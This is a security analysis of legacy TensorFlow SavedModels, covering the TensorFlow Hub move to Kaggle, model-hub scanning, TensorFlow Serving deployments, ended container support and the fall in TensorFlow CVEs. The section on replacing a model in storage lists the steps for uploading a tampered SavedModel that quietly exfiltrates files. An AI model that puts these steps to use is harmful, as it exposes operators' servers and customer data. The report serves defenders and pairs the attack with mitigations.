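Google is unlikely to let tfhub.dev lapse. It also runs the registry for all .dev domains, and in August 2025, well after the move, tfhub.dev still redirected to Kaggle's *Models* page.

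More plausibly, Google will eventually switch the redirect off. Programs without a cached copy would then fail with an error, which is inconvenient but not dangerous in itself. The danger would come when people hurried to find replacements.

Google's advice on tfhub.dev links is inconsistent. The README recommends replacing them with Kaggle links for the sake of "code health and debuggability". But the caching guide, which was still online in June 2026, says that code "can and should continue to use" the tfhub.dev addresses. The README's advice is better because a direct Kaggle link removes one party the user has to trust.

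### A library without new releases

Version 0.16.1 of tensorflow_hub came out on 30 January 2024, according to the *tensorflow hub* page from Snyk, a company that checks software packages for security problems. PyPI's *tensorflow hub* page still listed it as the newest version in April 2026.

The tensorflow-hub library is still widely downloaded. Cloudsmith's *tensorflow hub* page showed about 450,000 downloads a week in April 2026, or about 1.9 million a month, compared with about 2.1 million a month on Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-hub* page a year earlier. Automated tests account for an unknown share of both figures, but there is no sign of a collapse. In August 2026, TensorFlow's official installation guide still included instructions to install the library.

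Improvements to the library no longer reach its users, which is a greater concern than its age. Developers could add a check of each model's hash, for example, but it would not help anyone until they published a release. The library's age is not a serious weakness in itself, since the package is small and does a simple job, and Snyk lists no known vulnerabilities in its own code.

Automatic test builds continued for a while. depscope's *tf-hub-nightly* page lists one from September 2025, labelled as a preview of version 0.17. These builds get about 7,500 downloads a week, less than 2% of the stable version's, so a fix released only in a test build would miss nearly all users.

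The library also increasingly conflicts with newer software. Two weeks after the last release, renato-arantes (2024) described an error with TensorFlow 2.16 in a GitHub report titled *Bug*. In a later thread on Google's developer forum, also titled *Bug*, the user khteh reported being unable to import the library with TensorFlow 2.20 and Python 3.13. Those who replied advised going back to Python 3.12.

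That is safe for now, because Python 3.12 still receives security fixes. But people who solve each conflict by staying on an older version will eventually run software that no longer gets fixes. The old library can keep a whole system out of date, even if the library itself has no flaws.

### Abandoned publisher names

Publishers who have lost interest in TensorFlow may close their accounts. If Kaggle then lets someone else register the name, the new owner could upload a malicious SavedModel under the old address. Users who request a fixed version number would still be at risk, because an attacker who needs a version 2 can upload twice.

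Name reuse is a known problem on other hubs, but it is unclear whether Kaggle allows it. Neither Google's announcement of the move nor Kaggle's current upload instructions contains a rule about names whose owners have left. A company that depends on a model from a small publisher should therefore not assume that the name is protected. Kaggle could remove the doubt by publicly promising never to reissue a name.

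Google is unlikely to give up its own account, so links to its models are the least exposed. Links to models from small research groups and start-ups are the most exposed, because those publishers are the most likely to disappear.

An attacker could try a simpler version of the same trick with the deleted models, by registering the name of one of the four publishers on Kaggle and offering its lost models there. Old links probably wouldn't lead to that account, but someone searching for a missing model might well trust it.

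### What the hubs check

Digregorio's group compared the documented security measures of five model hubs in 2025. Hugging Face was the only one with active checks:

| Hub | Documented checks on uploaded models |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Scans for known malware, suspicious pickle files and leaked passwords, plus scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog |
| Kaggle Models | None |
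| TensorFlow Hub | None |
| Keras Hub | None |
| PyTorch Hub | None |

The move therefore took no documented scanning away from users, because TensorFlow Hub had none. But Google missed a chance to add some when it moved the collection to another site without documented scans, while the largest hub was adding several.

Kaggle's instructions from June 2026 still don't mention any scan of models. Kaggle may well run checks that it doesn't describe, since large companies often scan uploads without publishing details that could help attackers. But users can't rely on a check if they don't know that it exists or what it looks for. A scan in 2026 covered 10,000 Kaggle models, but it can't protect users from files uploaded later.

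Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle's security depends mainly on isolating its online notebooks and using standard file formats. Isolation protects people who run a model on Kaggle's machines, since a malicious graph there can't reach the files on their laptops, but it doesn't protect a company whose server downloads the model with `hub.load`. Using a standard format doesn't help much either if that format is SavedModel.

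Hugging Face's advantage is also smaller for SavedModels than the table suggests. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in a TensorFlow graph, and a search for leaked passwords protects the publisher, not the person who downloads the model. A scanner for known malicious files could easily miss a new graph made of ordinary TensorFlow ops. That leaves the two outside scanners. Digregorio's group got test attacks on Keras past the scanners on Hugging Face, so a "Safe" label there is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

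### Old links and new downloads

For old links, the move was probably better than the realistic alternatives. Google could have closed TensorFlow Hub, and users of more than 2,300 models would then have faced the problem that now affects 16 models. It could also have left the site running with nobody maintaining it. Instead, the models are on a site that Google still maintains, and old code reaches them without changes.

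The weak point is that users have to take Google's word that the mirrored models are identical to the originals, because few can check. Google ran both sites, so there is no particular reason to doubt it. A company with a copy from before November 2023 could compare its unpacked files with those on Kaggle. Comparing the archives' hashes would be less reliable, because two archives with the same contents can have different hashes.

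The move removed a check on new downloads, because Google had at least accepted every SavedModel on TensorFlow Hub, whereas one on Kaggle may be a stranger's upload from the day before. This could raise the share of new SavedModels that are malicious, even as fewer new ones appear. Nobody has published figures for both sites that would show whether it has.

Users can protect themselves against most of these failures by downloading a model once, testing it in a sandbox, recording the hashes of its files and then loading it only from their own storage. Companies that already keep internal copies no longer depend on the redirect or on the publisher's account. Google could make the first download safer by publishing hashes for the whole original collection, including the 16 deleted models if it still has the files. Anyone could then check a copy from any source.

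## Where do old SavedModels still run, and why are they hard to replace?

Old SavedModels run mostly on prediction servers inside companies and public bodies, but nobody has published a good count of them. TensorFlow still loads models that are many years old, and a team may struggle to get the code, data or approvals it needs to replace one. AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud and NVIDIA have stopped patching their standard TensorFlow containers, but many servers that already use them can keep running. An intruder can attack such a server even if its owner never downloads another model.

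### How TensorFlow Serving chooses a model

A typical deployment keeps each model in its own folder, often in a cloud storage bucket, with a numbered subfolder for each version. In a tutorial from TensorFlow (2018), the subfolder for an image classifier is named `1538687457`, which looks like a Unix timestamp for 4 October 2018. Naming subfolders by timestamp gives each new version a higher number than the last.

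At startup, TensorFlow Serving takes the path to the model's folder. By default, it loads the highest-numbered version and then checks the folder regularly for new ones, according to TensorFlow's configuration guide. When a higher-numbered version appears, the server switches to it. The default is to serve only one version at a time, according to *Package tensorflow.serving*, so the server stops serving the old one.

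This is convenient because a team can publish an update by copying a folder, without restarting the server or even having an account on it. The folder can be on a different machine. *Tensorflow Serving*, by the developer lukkiddd, describes a server that reads its models from an Amazon storage bucket, and gives an example of a server that checks for new versions once an hour.

Intel's model server also switches to the highest-numbered subfolder, and by default it checks for changes every second, according to OpenVINO's *Model Version Policy*.

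### Replacing a model in storage

Anyone who can write to the bucket can therefore choose which program the server runs. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker gets write access to the bucket, for example with a stolen password or by taking over the job that retrains the model.
2. They copy the current SavedModel and add ops that read a private file and send it to an outside server. They leave the original calculation alone, so the predictions stay the same.
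3. They upload the altered copy to a subfolder with a higher number.
4. TensorFlow Serving finds the subfolder at its next check and loads the model.
5. The added ops run when the first customer request arrives, or during loading if the attacker included warm-up requests.

The attacker doesn't need a bug in TensorFlow or a login for the server. A team that monitors prediction accuracy would see nothing unusual. The server may also have access to things more valuable than what the bucket holds, such as customers' data or passwords for other systems.

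One server often runs several models. According to TensorFlow's security policy, the server combines the graphs from several SavedModels and runs them in parallel, and users are responsible for isolating the models from each other. Anyone with write access to one unimportant model's folder could therefore put the data of every other model on that server at risk.

Insecure cloud settings would let a malicious graph do more damage. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports that 80% of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, run it with five insecure defaults at once, including full administrator rights and a direct connection to the internet. The data come from Orca, which sells cloud security, and the report does not separate prediction servers from notebooks used to develop models.

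The attack needs only a server that loads whatever appears in a folder, so the risk depends on how many such servers exist and who can write to their folders, not on the inflow of new SavedModels. Old models may be more exposed, because former employees and forgotten retraining jobs may still have write access. But they are also easier to monitor. If nobody has updated a model for four years, a new version is suspicious in itself, and a simple alert would catch it.

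#### What version pinning prevents

An operator can configure TensorFlow Serving to load only a specific version, such as 42, so that it ignores a new folder called 43. This setting is mainly for rolling back bad updates, but it also stops the simplest form of the attack.

It does not stop an attacker who replaces the files inside folder 42. The server would read the new files the next time it restarted, which might be months later.

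The attacker may also be able to remove the pin, which is set in a configuration file that the server can check for changes, just as it checks the model folders. In TensorFlow's example, this file is in the same folder as the models, so someone with write access to the whole folder could change both.

TensorFlow Serving also accepts a new configuration over the network. Someone who can send that request could point the server to a different folder without write access to the original one. Operators should therefore restrict access to this interface as well as write access to the bucket. The server only needs to read its models, so its account should not have write access.

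### How many are still in service?

No public source gives the number of SavedModels in service, or even the number of TensorFlow Serving installations. The available figures measure other things, and several come from companies that sell security products.

#### Container downloads

The largest figure comes from Docker Hub, the main public site for containers. Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow/serving* lists 77,032,001 downloads of the official TensorFlow Serving image. That averages more than 10 million a year since the first release, although the index last updated its record before April 2025.

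Like the download counts for TensorFlow's Python package, this total doesn't measure how many servers are running. It also can't fall, so it would still be high even if everyone had stopped using TensorFlow Serving last year.

#### Named users

Few organisations say publicly that they use TensorFlow Serving. *Package Usage*, part of the French government's index of open source code at code.gouv.fr, lists one: SocialGouv, the digital team of France's social ministries. SocialGouv documented how it used TensorFlow Serving for a public website on employment law. The team had not changed the documentation for about a year, so the listing does not show whether the server is still running.

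Suppliers provide indirect evidence of where old SavedModels still run. Minimus offers a TensorFlow Serving container with certified encryption for government and other regulated users. IBM's *TensorFlow Serving* page lists versions for IBM mainframes, including 2.4.0, which dates from around early 2021. Both companies presumably expect customers, and banks and governments are typical mainframe users. But neither page gives installation numbers.

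#### Cloud surveys

Surveys of cloud systems count AI in general. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports that at least 63% of organisations hosted AI models themselves, but it doesn't give a share for TensorFlow. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, examined hundreds of thousands of cloud environments and described its figures as lower bounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026).

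It found that 68% of the organisations that host models got at least some of them as part of third-party software, and 18% got all of them that way. That is about 43% and 11% of all the organisations in the data. A company could therefore run a SavedModel inside a document scanner or fraud detection product without knowing it. The company's developers could not replace the model, because only the supplier has the source.

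Companies also have trouble keeping track of the AI they chose themselves. In an earlier Wiz survey, 87% of respondents said they used AI services, and 25% did not know which ones were running in their systems. SavedModels would be even harder to track, because a SavedModel is only a folder of files and doesn't appear on a bill.

#### Internet scans

Researchers can also count servers that answer requests from the public internet. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that the security company Censys found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The article doesn't give a separate figure for TensorFlow Serving.

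Even a good scan would miss most of the servers that matter, because a prediction server normally sits behind a website or an app, where only the company's other machines can reach it. A scan mostly finds servers exposed by mistake, and a single scan can't show how long they stay exposed. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) makes this point about single scans in discussing earlier counts of Ollama, a program for running language models. The paper describes its study, which followed exposed Ollama servers for about a year, as probably the first of that length for any language model server. A similar study of TensorFlow Serving would show how long exposed servers last, but it would still miss the servers inside company networks.

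JetBrains cites commercial data showing that more than 23,000 companies use TensorFlow, which is the best remaining clue to how many SavedModels are in service. If half of those companies each run one, the total is more than 10,000, and a few large companies with hundreds of models could raise it considerably. AWS and Google could replace this guess with real numbers because they can see how many of their customers' prediction servers use a TensorFlow container.

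### Why old models still work

TensorFlow's developers promise that a SavedModel will load in any later version with the same major number, the part before the first dot. A model saved with TensorFlow 2.0 in 2019 should therefore load in version 2.21, released in March 2026. The developers also promise that a model made with version 1 will run in version 2 if it uses only fully supported features.

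Under TensorFlow's rules, developers can remove an op only in a new major version. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) explains that Google now plans only minor and patch releases for TensorFlow. So unless Google changes its plans, old graphs should keep working for as long as TensorFlow does.

The promise helps security because an operator can usually move an old model to a patched version of TensorFlow without rebuilding it. But it prevents TensorFlow's developers from removing the file ops in a minor release, even if they decided the danger outweighed the benefit.

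A TensorFlow graph can include a list of "bad consumers", the faulty TensorFlow versions that must refuse to run it. TensorFlow writes this list when someone creates the graph, so the list in a model from 2020 can't exclude a version because of a dangerous bug found in 2024.

#### Missing code and data

The promise covers running a model but not changing it. TensorFlow warns that the functions needed to build or modify an old model may no longer exist in a newer version, so a company's SavedModel can still work after its training code has stopped running.

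A SavedModel can outlast the code and training data used to create it because it doesn't need them to run. The developer may have left with the only copy of the code, or the company may have deleted the training data to comply with privacy rules. Nobody notices the loss while the server keeps returning predictions. No survey shows how often this happens, but similar losses are common with old software.

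#### Tests and approvals

Even a simple upgrade of TensorFlow can change a model's results slightly. TensorFlow guarantees only that an op's results will be approximately accurate, not that the exact numbers will stay the same. The difference doesn't matter in a photo app, but a bank that refuses loans for scores below 0.5 could turn down an applicant whose score moves from 0.5001 to 0.4999.

A bank or hospital may therefore have to test the model again, document the results and get someone to approve the change. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI framework support policy* advises customers to test their models thoroughly after every version change, however small. This is sensible advice, but following it takes more work than leaving the server alone.

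#### Good performance

Some teams keep TensorFlow Serving because it works well. *On the Cost of Model-Serving Frameworks* (De Rosa, Bromberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five servers on malware detection, cryptocurrency price forecasts, image classification and sentiment analysis. TensorFlow Serving outperformed the other four on deep learning models. The comparison did not include newer servers for language models, such as vLLM, but a company with an old image classifier has little use for those.

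Google is not pressing these users to leave TensorFlow either. Kuppala and Witcher write that it still provides stability for production, and they recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new generative AI work.

### When support ends

Many operators run TensorFlow from a ready-made container, supplied by a cloud provider or NVIDIA, that also includes the operating system, drivers and other libraries. When the supplier stops updating the container, none of this software receives fixes through it any more.

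| Product | Last TensorFlow version | End of patches | End of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Deep Learning Containers | 2.19 | 11 March 2026 | No date listed |
| Google Cloud prebuilt inference containers | 2.15 | 14 July 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud Deep Learning Containers | 2.17 | 11 July 2025 | 11 July 2026 |
| NVIDIA TensorFlow 2 containers | TensorFlow 2 | June 2025, with all support ending on 25 July | No date listed |
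| TensorFlow in NVIDIA's Triton server | Included up to Triton 25.02 | No updates in later Triton containers | Users can still build it from source |

The dates come from the providers' own pages, which do not always agree. In June 2026, AWS's *Framework Support Policy* still listed TensorFlow 2.19 under "Supported Frameworks", although the end-of-patch date in the same table had passed three months earlier. AWS's *TensorFlow Release Notes* list every 2.19 image as deprecated and without security patches, so the date is a better guide for operators than the heading.

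Google Cloud's *Prebuilt containers for inference and explanation* lists the end dates for Google's inference containers. Google also lists a nightly build of a faster TensorFlow version with no end date, but few companies would want to run a daily test build in production. Google Cloud's guide to choosing an image gives the end dates for its more general Deep Learning Containers.

NVIDIA was the first to move away from TensorFlow, and its *End of Life Notices* recommend switching to alternatives such as JAX with Keras. In March 2025, it stopped including a ready-made TensorFlow component in Triton, its server for models from many libraries, according to *Triton Inference Server Release 25.03*. Users who want to keep the component have to compile it themselves or stay on the February version, which is easier but leaves the whole server out of date.

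Not all of these dates are signs of TensorFlow's decline. Google's newest PyTorch inference container stopped receiving patches on the same day as the TensorFlow one. In *Support dying for prebuilt containers on Vertex AI training?*, a user of Google's developer forum complained that Google offered only seriously outdated versions of both libraries for training. By contrast, AWS's *DLAMI Support Policy Table*, which covers its ready-made machine images, listed four supported versions of PyTorch and none of TensorFlow in April 2026.

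#### What operators lose

When support for a TensorFlow version ends, existing prediction servers on Google's inference service continue to work, but Google stops publishing new images for that version and may refuse to help with problems until the customer upgrades. If someone finds a security vulnerability, Google may delete servers that use an unsupported version.

After the end of availability, customers can't create new prediction servers with the image, and Google may delete existing ones. These rules will apply to the TensorFlow containers from 14 January 2027. Google Cloud's *Deep Learning Containers framework support policy*, which covers its other containers, has the same two stages but doesn't mention deletion.

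AWS customers stop getting security patches and bug fixes when an image expires. AWS also doesn't offer expired images in new regions, according to its *Prebuilt SageMaker image support policy*. This could block a company that has to move its data to another country.

A neglected server loses less than these rules suggest, because it may never have received the patches. AWS patches its Deep Learning Containers by publishing a new image, and customers have to delete the old one and download the replacement. Google also makes customers responsible for upgrading. Woo reports that in Orca's data, 99.9% of alerts about AI vulnerabilities with an available fix were still unpatched. That figure may partly reflect how Orca counts, because if alerts disappear once someone installs the fix, most of those left will be unpatched. But it is consistent with people installing AI software and then not updating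 it.

Deleting old servers would be disruptive, but it is one of the few things that would force companies to find their legacy SavedModels. Some companies would retire the models. Others would probably move the same SavedModels into their own containers, which only they would be responsible for updating. They could easily use an old version of TensorFlow Serving, because Docker Hub has more than 400 versions of the image.

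A company that builds its own container can still keep most of it up to date. Verity, which publishes patched copies of containers, found 93 known vulnerabilities in the official image of TensorFlow Serving 2.20.0 and fixed 61 of them with an automatic patching tool. The others had no fix yet.

### Ways to replace or contain an old model

Costs vary too much between companies for a general price, but the options usually rank like this, from most to least expensive:

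| Option | What the company needs | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain in another library | Training data and someone who can rebuild the model | Tampered training data and the weaknesses of the new format |
| Export again from source | The model's code and trustworthy weights | An intruder can still replace the new SavedModel |
| Convert to ONNX | A graph that ONNX can represent | The conversion may run harmful ops, and tampered weights carry over |
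| Keep the model in a sandbox | An isolated server and a record of the files' hashes | A malicious graph stays in service and can still falsify predictions |

Retraining makes most sense for a model that needs replacing anyway, for example because its predictions have become less accurate. It doesn't necessarily end the use of SavedModels, because a company that follows NVIDIA's advice and moves to JAX with Keras may well export the retrained model as a SavedModel for its existing server.

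Exporting again is often the best choice for a model that the company built itself. Without needing the training data, developers can load the old weights into a clean copy of the model's code, save a new SavedModel and compare its predictions with those of the original. Any op that an attacker added to the old graph disappears, because the new graph comes from the code. But if the attacker also changed the weights, for example to make a spam filter ignore certain messages, the new model will have the same fault.

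#### Does a converter have to load the model?

The usual converter, tf2onnx, opens a SavedModel with TensorFlow's own loader before translating the graph, so loading steps such as filling lookup tables can also run during conversion. The converter then simplifies the graph, which can include precomputing parts whose inputs are fixed.

The published attacks on plain graphs run at inference, so most would probably not work during a conversion. But loading a SavedModel can still run content from the file. Anyone who converts a stranger's SavedModel should therefore do it on an isolated machine with no network connection and no private data, and copy only the ONNX file off that machine.

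The converted model is safer to run because standard ONNX has no equivalent of TensorFlow's file ops. A converter that encounters one has to stop, leave it out or mark it as unsupported. A failed conversion is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of an attack because harmless models also use ops that ONNX lacks. Models that split text into words inside the graph are a likely source of such failures. Even a successful conversion can change the model's outputs slightly, so a regulated company would still need to test and approve the new version.

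#### Keeping the model in a sandbox

A company that can't replace a model can limit what the model can reach. The model should run under its own account, with read access to its own folder and nothing else. The server should answer requests from the company's application but be unable to open connections to the internet. Models from different sources should run on separate servers.

A sandbox that blocks private files, outside connections and write access would stop the four published attacks that Digregorio and colleagues tested from doing much harm, because they depend on that access. It would not stop a graph from giving false predictions or from leaking data through its predictions, which HiddenLayer has demonstrated. A sandbox therefore gives much less protection when a malicious model handles medical records than when it handles harmless data, because the model must process those records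 to work.

The sandbox also needs maintenance. Someone has to update the operating system and TensorFlow, and check that later changes haven't restored the server's internet access. Sandboxing costs little in the first year, but over ten years a company may spend more on it than it would have spent replacing the model.

### Why a fingerprint doesn't prove who made a model

A SavedModel's `fingerprint.pb` file does not reliably reveal tampering, though it looks as if it would. TensorFlow calculates the file's hashes from the model's contents without using a secret, so anyone who alters the model can save it with a matching fingerprint.

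The fingerprint is useful if the operator stored a copy of it elsewhere when the model was known to be good, because a mismatch then shows that something has changed. A list of SHA-256 hashes for every file is better, because TensorFlow's hashes are only 64 bits long, which is enough to prevent accidental mix-ups but not to stop someone who deliberately constructs a match.

The signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for the list of hashes, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker can change the model and recalculate the hashes, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

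The check also has to specify whose signature is acceptable, since attackers can sign files with their own keys. For example, the command in Verity's instructions for its TensorFlow Serving container verifies the signature and checks that it belongs to Verity's own build process on GitHub.

The original maker of a legacy SavedModel may no longer exist or may have no reason to sign it. The company using the model can sign its own copy after testing it. This signature proves that the server has the copy the company approved, but it also covers any malicious op that was already in the file.

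Operators also have to check the signature before the model loads. TensorFlow's configuration guide doesn't describe a setting for this, so they have to add the check themselves. If a separate program checks the files and then copies them to the bucket, an intruder can still replace them afterwards.

One solution is to put the SavedModel inside the container image, sign the whole image and have the system verify it before starting the server. TensorFlow Serving then reads the model from the image and no longer depends on the bucket. The team can no longer publish an update by just copying a folder, but this matters little for a model that nobody has updated for years.

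## Is TensorFlow itself still being patched?

Google still patches the newest version of TensorFlow, but it has largely stopped patching older ones. Until late 2022 it usually fixed a vulnerability in three or more older versions at once. Since March 2023 each version has received at most one patch release, usually around the time its successor came out.

New CVEs for TensorFlow also almost stopped after that month. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because Google has narrowed its definition of a vulnerability. Patches also can't stop a harmful graph built from ordinary ops.

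### What Google promised

TensorFlow 2.21 came out on 6 March 2026 with a statement about the library's future. In it, Kuppala and Witcher wrote that Google would "exclusively focus" on three kinds of work:

- fixing security vulnerabilities and critical bugs
- keeping TensorFlow compatible with the software it depends on, including new versions of Python
- reviewing critical bug fixes from outside contributors

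They also said that Google was increasing its resources for this work because users had asked for faster fixes and updates. The commitment covers TensorFlow Serving and nine related projects. The list does not include the tensorflow_hub download library.

The promise would be hard to break because it is vague. It gives no staff numbers or deadlines and doesn't mention older versions. Google will publish new releases "as required", and Google decides when they are required.

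### What Google has released since

Google has released little since then. In June 2026, version 2.21.0 was still the newest in the public archive of TensorFlow (2026). depscope's *tf-nightly* lists a test build of version 2.22 from 24 September, so the next version was probably still in development more than six months after the last one. According to TensorFlow's current security policy, Google generally fixes reported bugs in batches with a "quarterly release". That was accurate in 2022, when Google released four new versions, but it released only two in 2025.

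A quiet six months could mean that nobody reported a serious bug. Python support is a better test, because Google promised timely updates for new Python releases. Python 3.14 came out in October 2025, but TensorFlow 2.21 supports only Python 3.10 to 3.13 (Google, 2026). If version 2.22 adds support for 3.14, that support will come about a year late.

NewReleases' *github tensorflow/serving 2.20.0* lists no major features for that version of TensorFlow Serving. Many of the changes are bug fixes or build updates, including a repair to the server's startup in Docker. Release Alert, a site that tracks software releases, dates the newest Serving release, probably 2.20.0, to 23 April 2026, eight months after TensorFlow 2.20 and seven weeks after TensorFlow 2.21.

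This delay matters because TensorFlow is compiled into the server, so an operator can't upgrade the library separately and has to wait for a new Serving release or build the server from source. The package that Python programs use to send requests to the server was even further behind. In May 2026 its newest version was still Google's *tensorflow-serving-api 2.19.1* (2025), released the previous August.

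TFX, Google's toolset for building machine learning pipelines, also has a new version that works with TensorFlow 2.21. To make it compatible, its developers dropped several packages they describe as outdated or incompatible, according to NewReleases' *github tensorflow/tfx v1.21.0*. One was TensorFlow Text, which is among the projects Google promised to maintain.

So Google is doing the kind of work it promised, but there is no visible sign yet of the extra resources.

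### Counting the vulnerabilities

Debian, a Linux distribution that tracks known flaws in the software it packages, listed 429 CVEs for TensorFlow in January 2026. The table compares Debian's list with the yearly counts in stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*.

| Year | Debian, by the year in the CVE number | stack.watch, by publication date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | Not listed |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 |
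| 2020 | 34 | 35 |
| 2021 | 201 | 201 |
| 2022 | 164 | 164 |
| 2023 | 22 | 22 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 429 | 432 |

The two lists agree almost completely. A CVE gets its number when someone reserves it, which can be long before publication, so the lists put some flaws in different years. The totals differ by three because Debian leaves out three records: a crash in TensorFlow Serving, a bug that makes TensorFlow 2.18 return random results, and a flaw in Java code that unpacks SavedModels.

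Other totals are lower. The vulnerability index *tensorflow* listed 404 CVEs in November 2026, probably because it includes those filed under the vendor name "tensorflow" but not "Google". vuln.today's *Tensorflow* lists 371, with no explanation for the difference.

Databases can also give an old flaw a new number. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3135* (2026) described a bug that let an altered SavedModel crash TensorFlow when the file was loaded. TensorFlow's developers had fixed the bug in early 2022. Anyone counting these entries by year would wrongly conclude that researchers had found a new flaw in 2026.

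All the lists show the same sharp drop in CVEs. Almost all of those published in 2023 came out in March. The 404-entry index has only four from the following three and a half years, and one of those concerns Intel's own build of TensorFlow.

### Why did new CVEs almost stop?

#### Fewer bugs

TensorFlow's developers fixed hundreds of bugs between 2020 and 2023, many of them in ops that did not check the size or shape of their input. Sometimes they removed the code altogether. According to the release notes for version 2.9, they deleted everything related to boosted trees, a traditional machine learning method, because of security problems.

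This must have helped, but it can't explain why the reports stopped so suddenly. NIST's *CVE-2022-23569 Detail*, which covers a group of crashes in early 2022, warns that similar ones might still exist. Bugs normally become harder to find over several years rather than running out in a single month.

#### Fewer people looking

Finding these bugs was partly automated. *AIModel Mutator Finding Vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (Feng, 2021) describes a tool that feeds edge-case inputs to TensorFlow's ops, such as empty arrays and arrays with a dimension of zero. A small team with a tool like this can report dozens of bugs in a few months.

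A few groups produced most of the reports. Of the 170 advisories from 2022 on TensorFlow's own list, researchers at Brown University have sole or shared credit for 42, TensorFlow's developers for 39, and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 for 20. In 2023, Qihoo 360 reported 15 of the 20 advisories, so most of that year's reports would have disappeared if that one team had moved on to another project.

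#### A changed rule

TensorFlow's older documentation shows that Google's earlier security policy treated any bug as a vulnerability if it made TensorFlow access memory it doesn't own or "terminate in an unclean way". Under the current policy, a memory error counts as a vulnerability only if it can be exploited through a benign model.

TensorFlow's current policy also calls for bug reports to include a working exploit against one of the models that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published on tfhub.dev, and a description of who could use the exploit and what they would gain. Under the old policy, a researcher could report a short script that crashed a single op.

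Most of the old CVEs would probably fail this test. About a third of the 2022 advisories are for `CHECK` failures, in which TensorFlow detects an impossible value and aborts the whole program. The altered SavedModel that OSV describes would fail the test too, because the attack requires the victim to load an untrusted model.

The new rule also gives researchers less reason to look for these bugs, because they are less likely to be credited with a CVE.

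The timing is less clear. A copy of TensorFlow's documentation shows that the new policy was in place by 20 May 2024, fourteen months after the last large batch of CVEs. Google may have changed its practice before it changed the written policy, or the reports may have stopped before the policy changed.

#### Staff changes

Google doesn't publish how many people work on TensorFlow's security, so the evidence is indirect. Of the 39 advisories in 2022 for vulnerabilities that TensorFlow's developers found themselves, 30 were in the first batch, which they fixed for version 2.8. They found only nine more that year and were not credited with any in 2023. The developers may have moved to other work, or they may just have finished an internal review.

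#### Weighing the explanations

A change in how Google handled reports best fits the sudden stop. Google also stopped patching several older versions at once in March 2023, and the two changes are unlikely to have coincided by chance. Fewer bugs and fewer researchers probably contributed, but neither would explain the timing.

The decline in CVEs is therefore not a good measure of how many bugs remain. Google can still fix a crash as an ordinary bug without publishing a CVE, and then a company that checks its software against CVE lists won't learn that its old version has the bug. Google can also publish a CVE long after the fix. The CVE for a crash in the `upper_bound` op came out in July 2024, a year after the crash was fixed.

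The high numbers from 2021 and 2022 do not show that TensorFlow was unusually dangerous either. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* reports that 260 of the 432 CVEs have a public exploit, but none is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Many of those exploits are probably short scripts that crash TensorFlow on the researcher's own machine.

### Two recent vulnerabilities

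#### CVE-2025-0649: crashing TensorFlow Serving

This flaw affects TensorFlow Serving up to version 2.18.0 and became public on 6 May 2025. The server accepts requests in JSON, a text format in which lists can contain other lists. While converting this input to text, a function in the server calls itself repeatedly, with no limit. Each call uses some of the stack, the memory set aside for function calls, and the server crashes when the stack is full.

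Anyone who can send a request to the server may be able to crash it without supplying a malicious SavedModel. According to TensorFlow's older policy, the server has no built-in authentication by default. The flaw can take a service offline, but the published description doesn't mention stolen data or code execution.

Versions after 2.18.0 are not listed as affected, so upgrading should solve the problem. Operators who can't upgrade can put the server behind another program that rejects deeply nested requests.

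#### CVE-2026-2492: loading a plugin from an unsafe folder

Debian's *CVE-2026-2492* describes a flaw in how TensorFlow loads plugins for HDF5, a file format for large arrays of numbers. TensorFlow looks for the plugins in an unsecured location, so an attacker with a limited account on the machine could put a malicious plugin there. If someone with more access then started TensorFlow, the plugin would run with that person's permissions.

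This is mainly a danger on shared computers, such as a university's GPU server. It could also help an intruder who has broken into a company's machine through a weak account gain more access to it.

Google included the fix in a test version of TensorFlow 2.21 on 9 February 2026. The CVE became public on 20 February, and for two weeks after that, users could get Google's fix only in a test version, until the finished version came out on 6 March. By April, Google had not released a patch for version 2.20, which was then eight months old.

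Debian, by contrast, added the fix to its own package of TensorFlow 2.14.1, a version from November 2023. This shows that at least one much older version could be fixed.

Upgrading to TensorFlow 2.21 does not necessarily fix CVE-2026-1462, the flaw in Keras, because 2.21 accepts any Keras version 3.12.0 or later, so users have to check both packages.

### When Google stopped patching older versions

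Carrying a fix back to an older version is called backporting. It lets users fix a vulnerability without taking on all the other changes in a new release. Google's release dates show how its practice changed:

| Date | Older versions patched |
|---|---|
| 6 January 2021 | 1.15, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 |
| 15 June 2021 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| 2 February 2022 | 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 |
| 16 November 2022 | 2.8, 2.9 and 2.10 |
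| 20 March 2023 | 2.11 |
| 12 March 2025 | 2.18 |
| 13 August 2025 | 2.19 |
| 6 March 2026 | None |

Under TensorFlow's older policy, its developers promised fixes, wherever possible, for every version up to a year old. In September 2022, for example, they published a final patch with 59 security fixes for version 2.7, which was then ten months old.

The promise ended in practice on 20 March 2023, when version 2.11.1 was released with fixes that 2.10 and 2.9 did not receive, though they were only six and ten months old. According to the 2.11.1 release notes, reproduced by ecosyste.ms (2025), that version would get no more security fixes either, and users could move to the latest version or patch the code themselves.

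Every version from 2.11 to 2.19 received one patch release, usually within a few days of the next version's release. The patches included changes besides security fixes; the one for 2.18 also relaxed a limit on which versions of another package users could install, according to NewReleases' *pypi tensorflow 2.18.1*. Version 2.20 had received no patch by April 2026.

Backporting takes work. In November 2022 the developers left one fix out of version 2.8 because it depended on a mathematics library that had changed between 2.8 and 2.9. Testing each fix on three or four old versions must have taken a lot of time when there were 200 CVEs a year. With one or two a year, Google could easily go back to patching every version from the previous twelve months.

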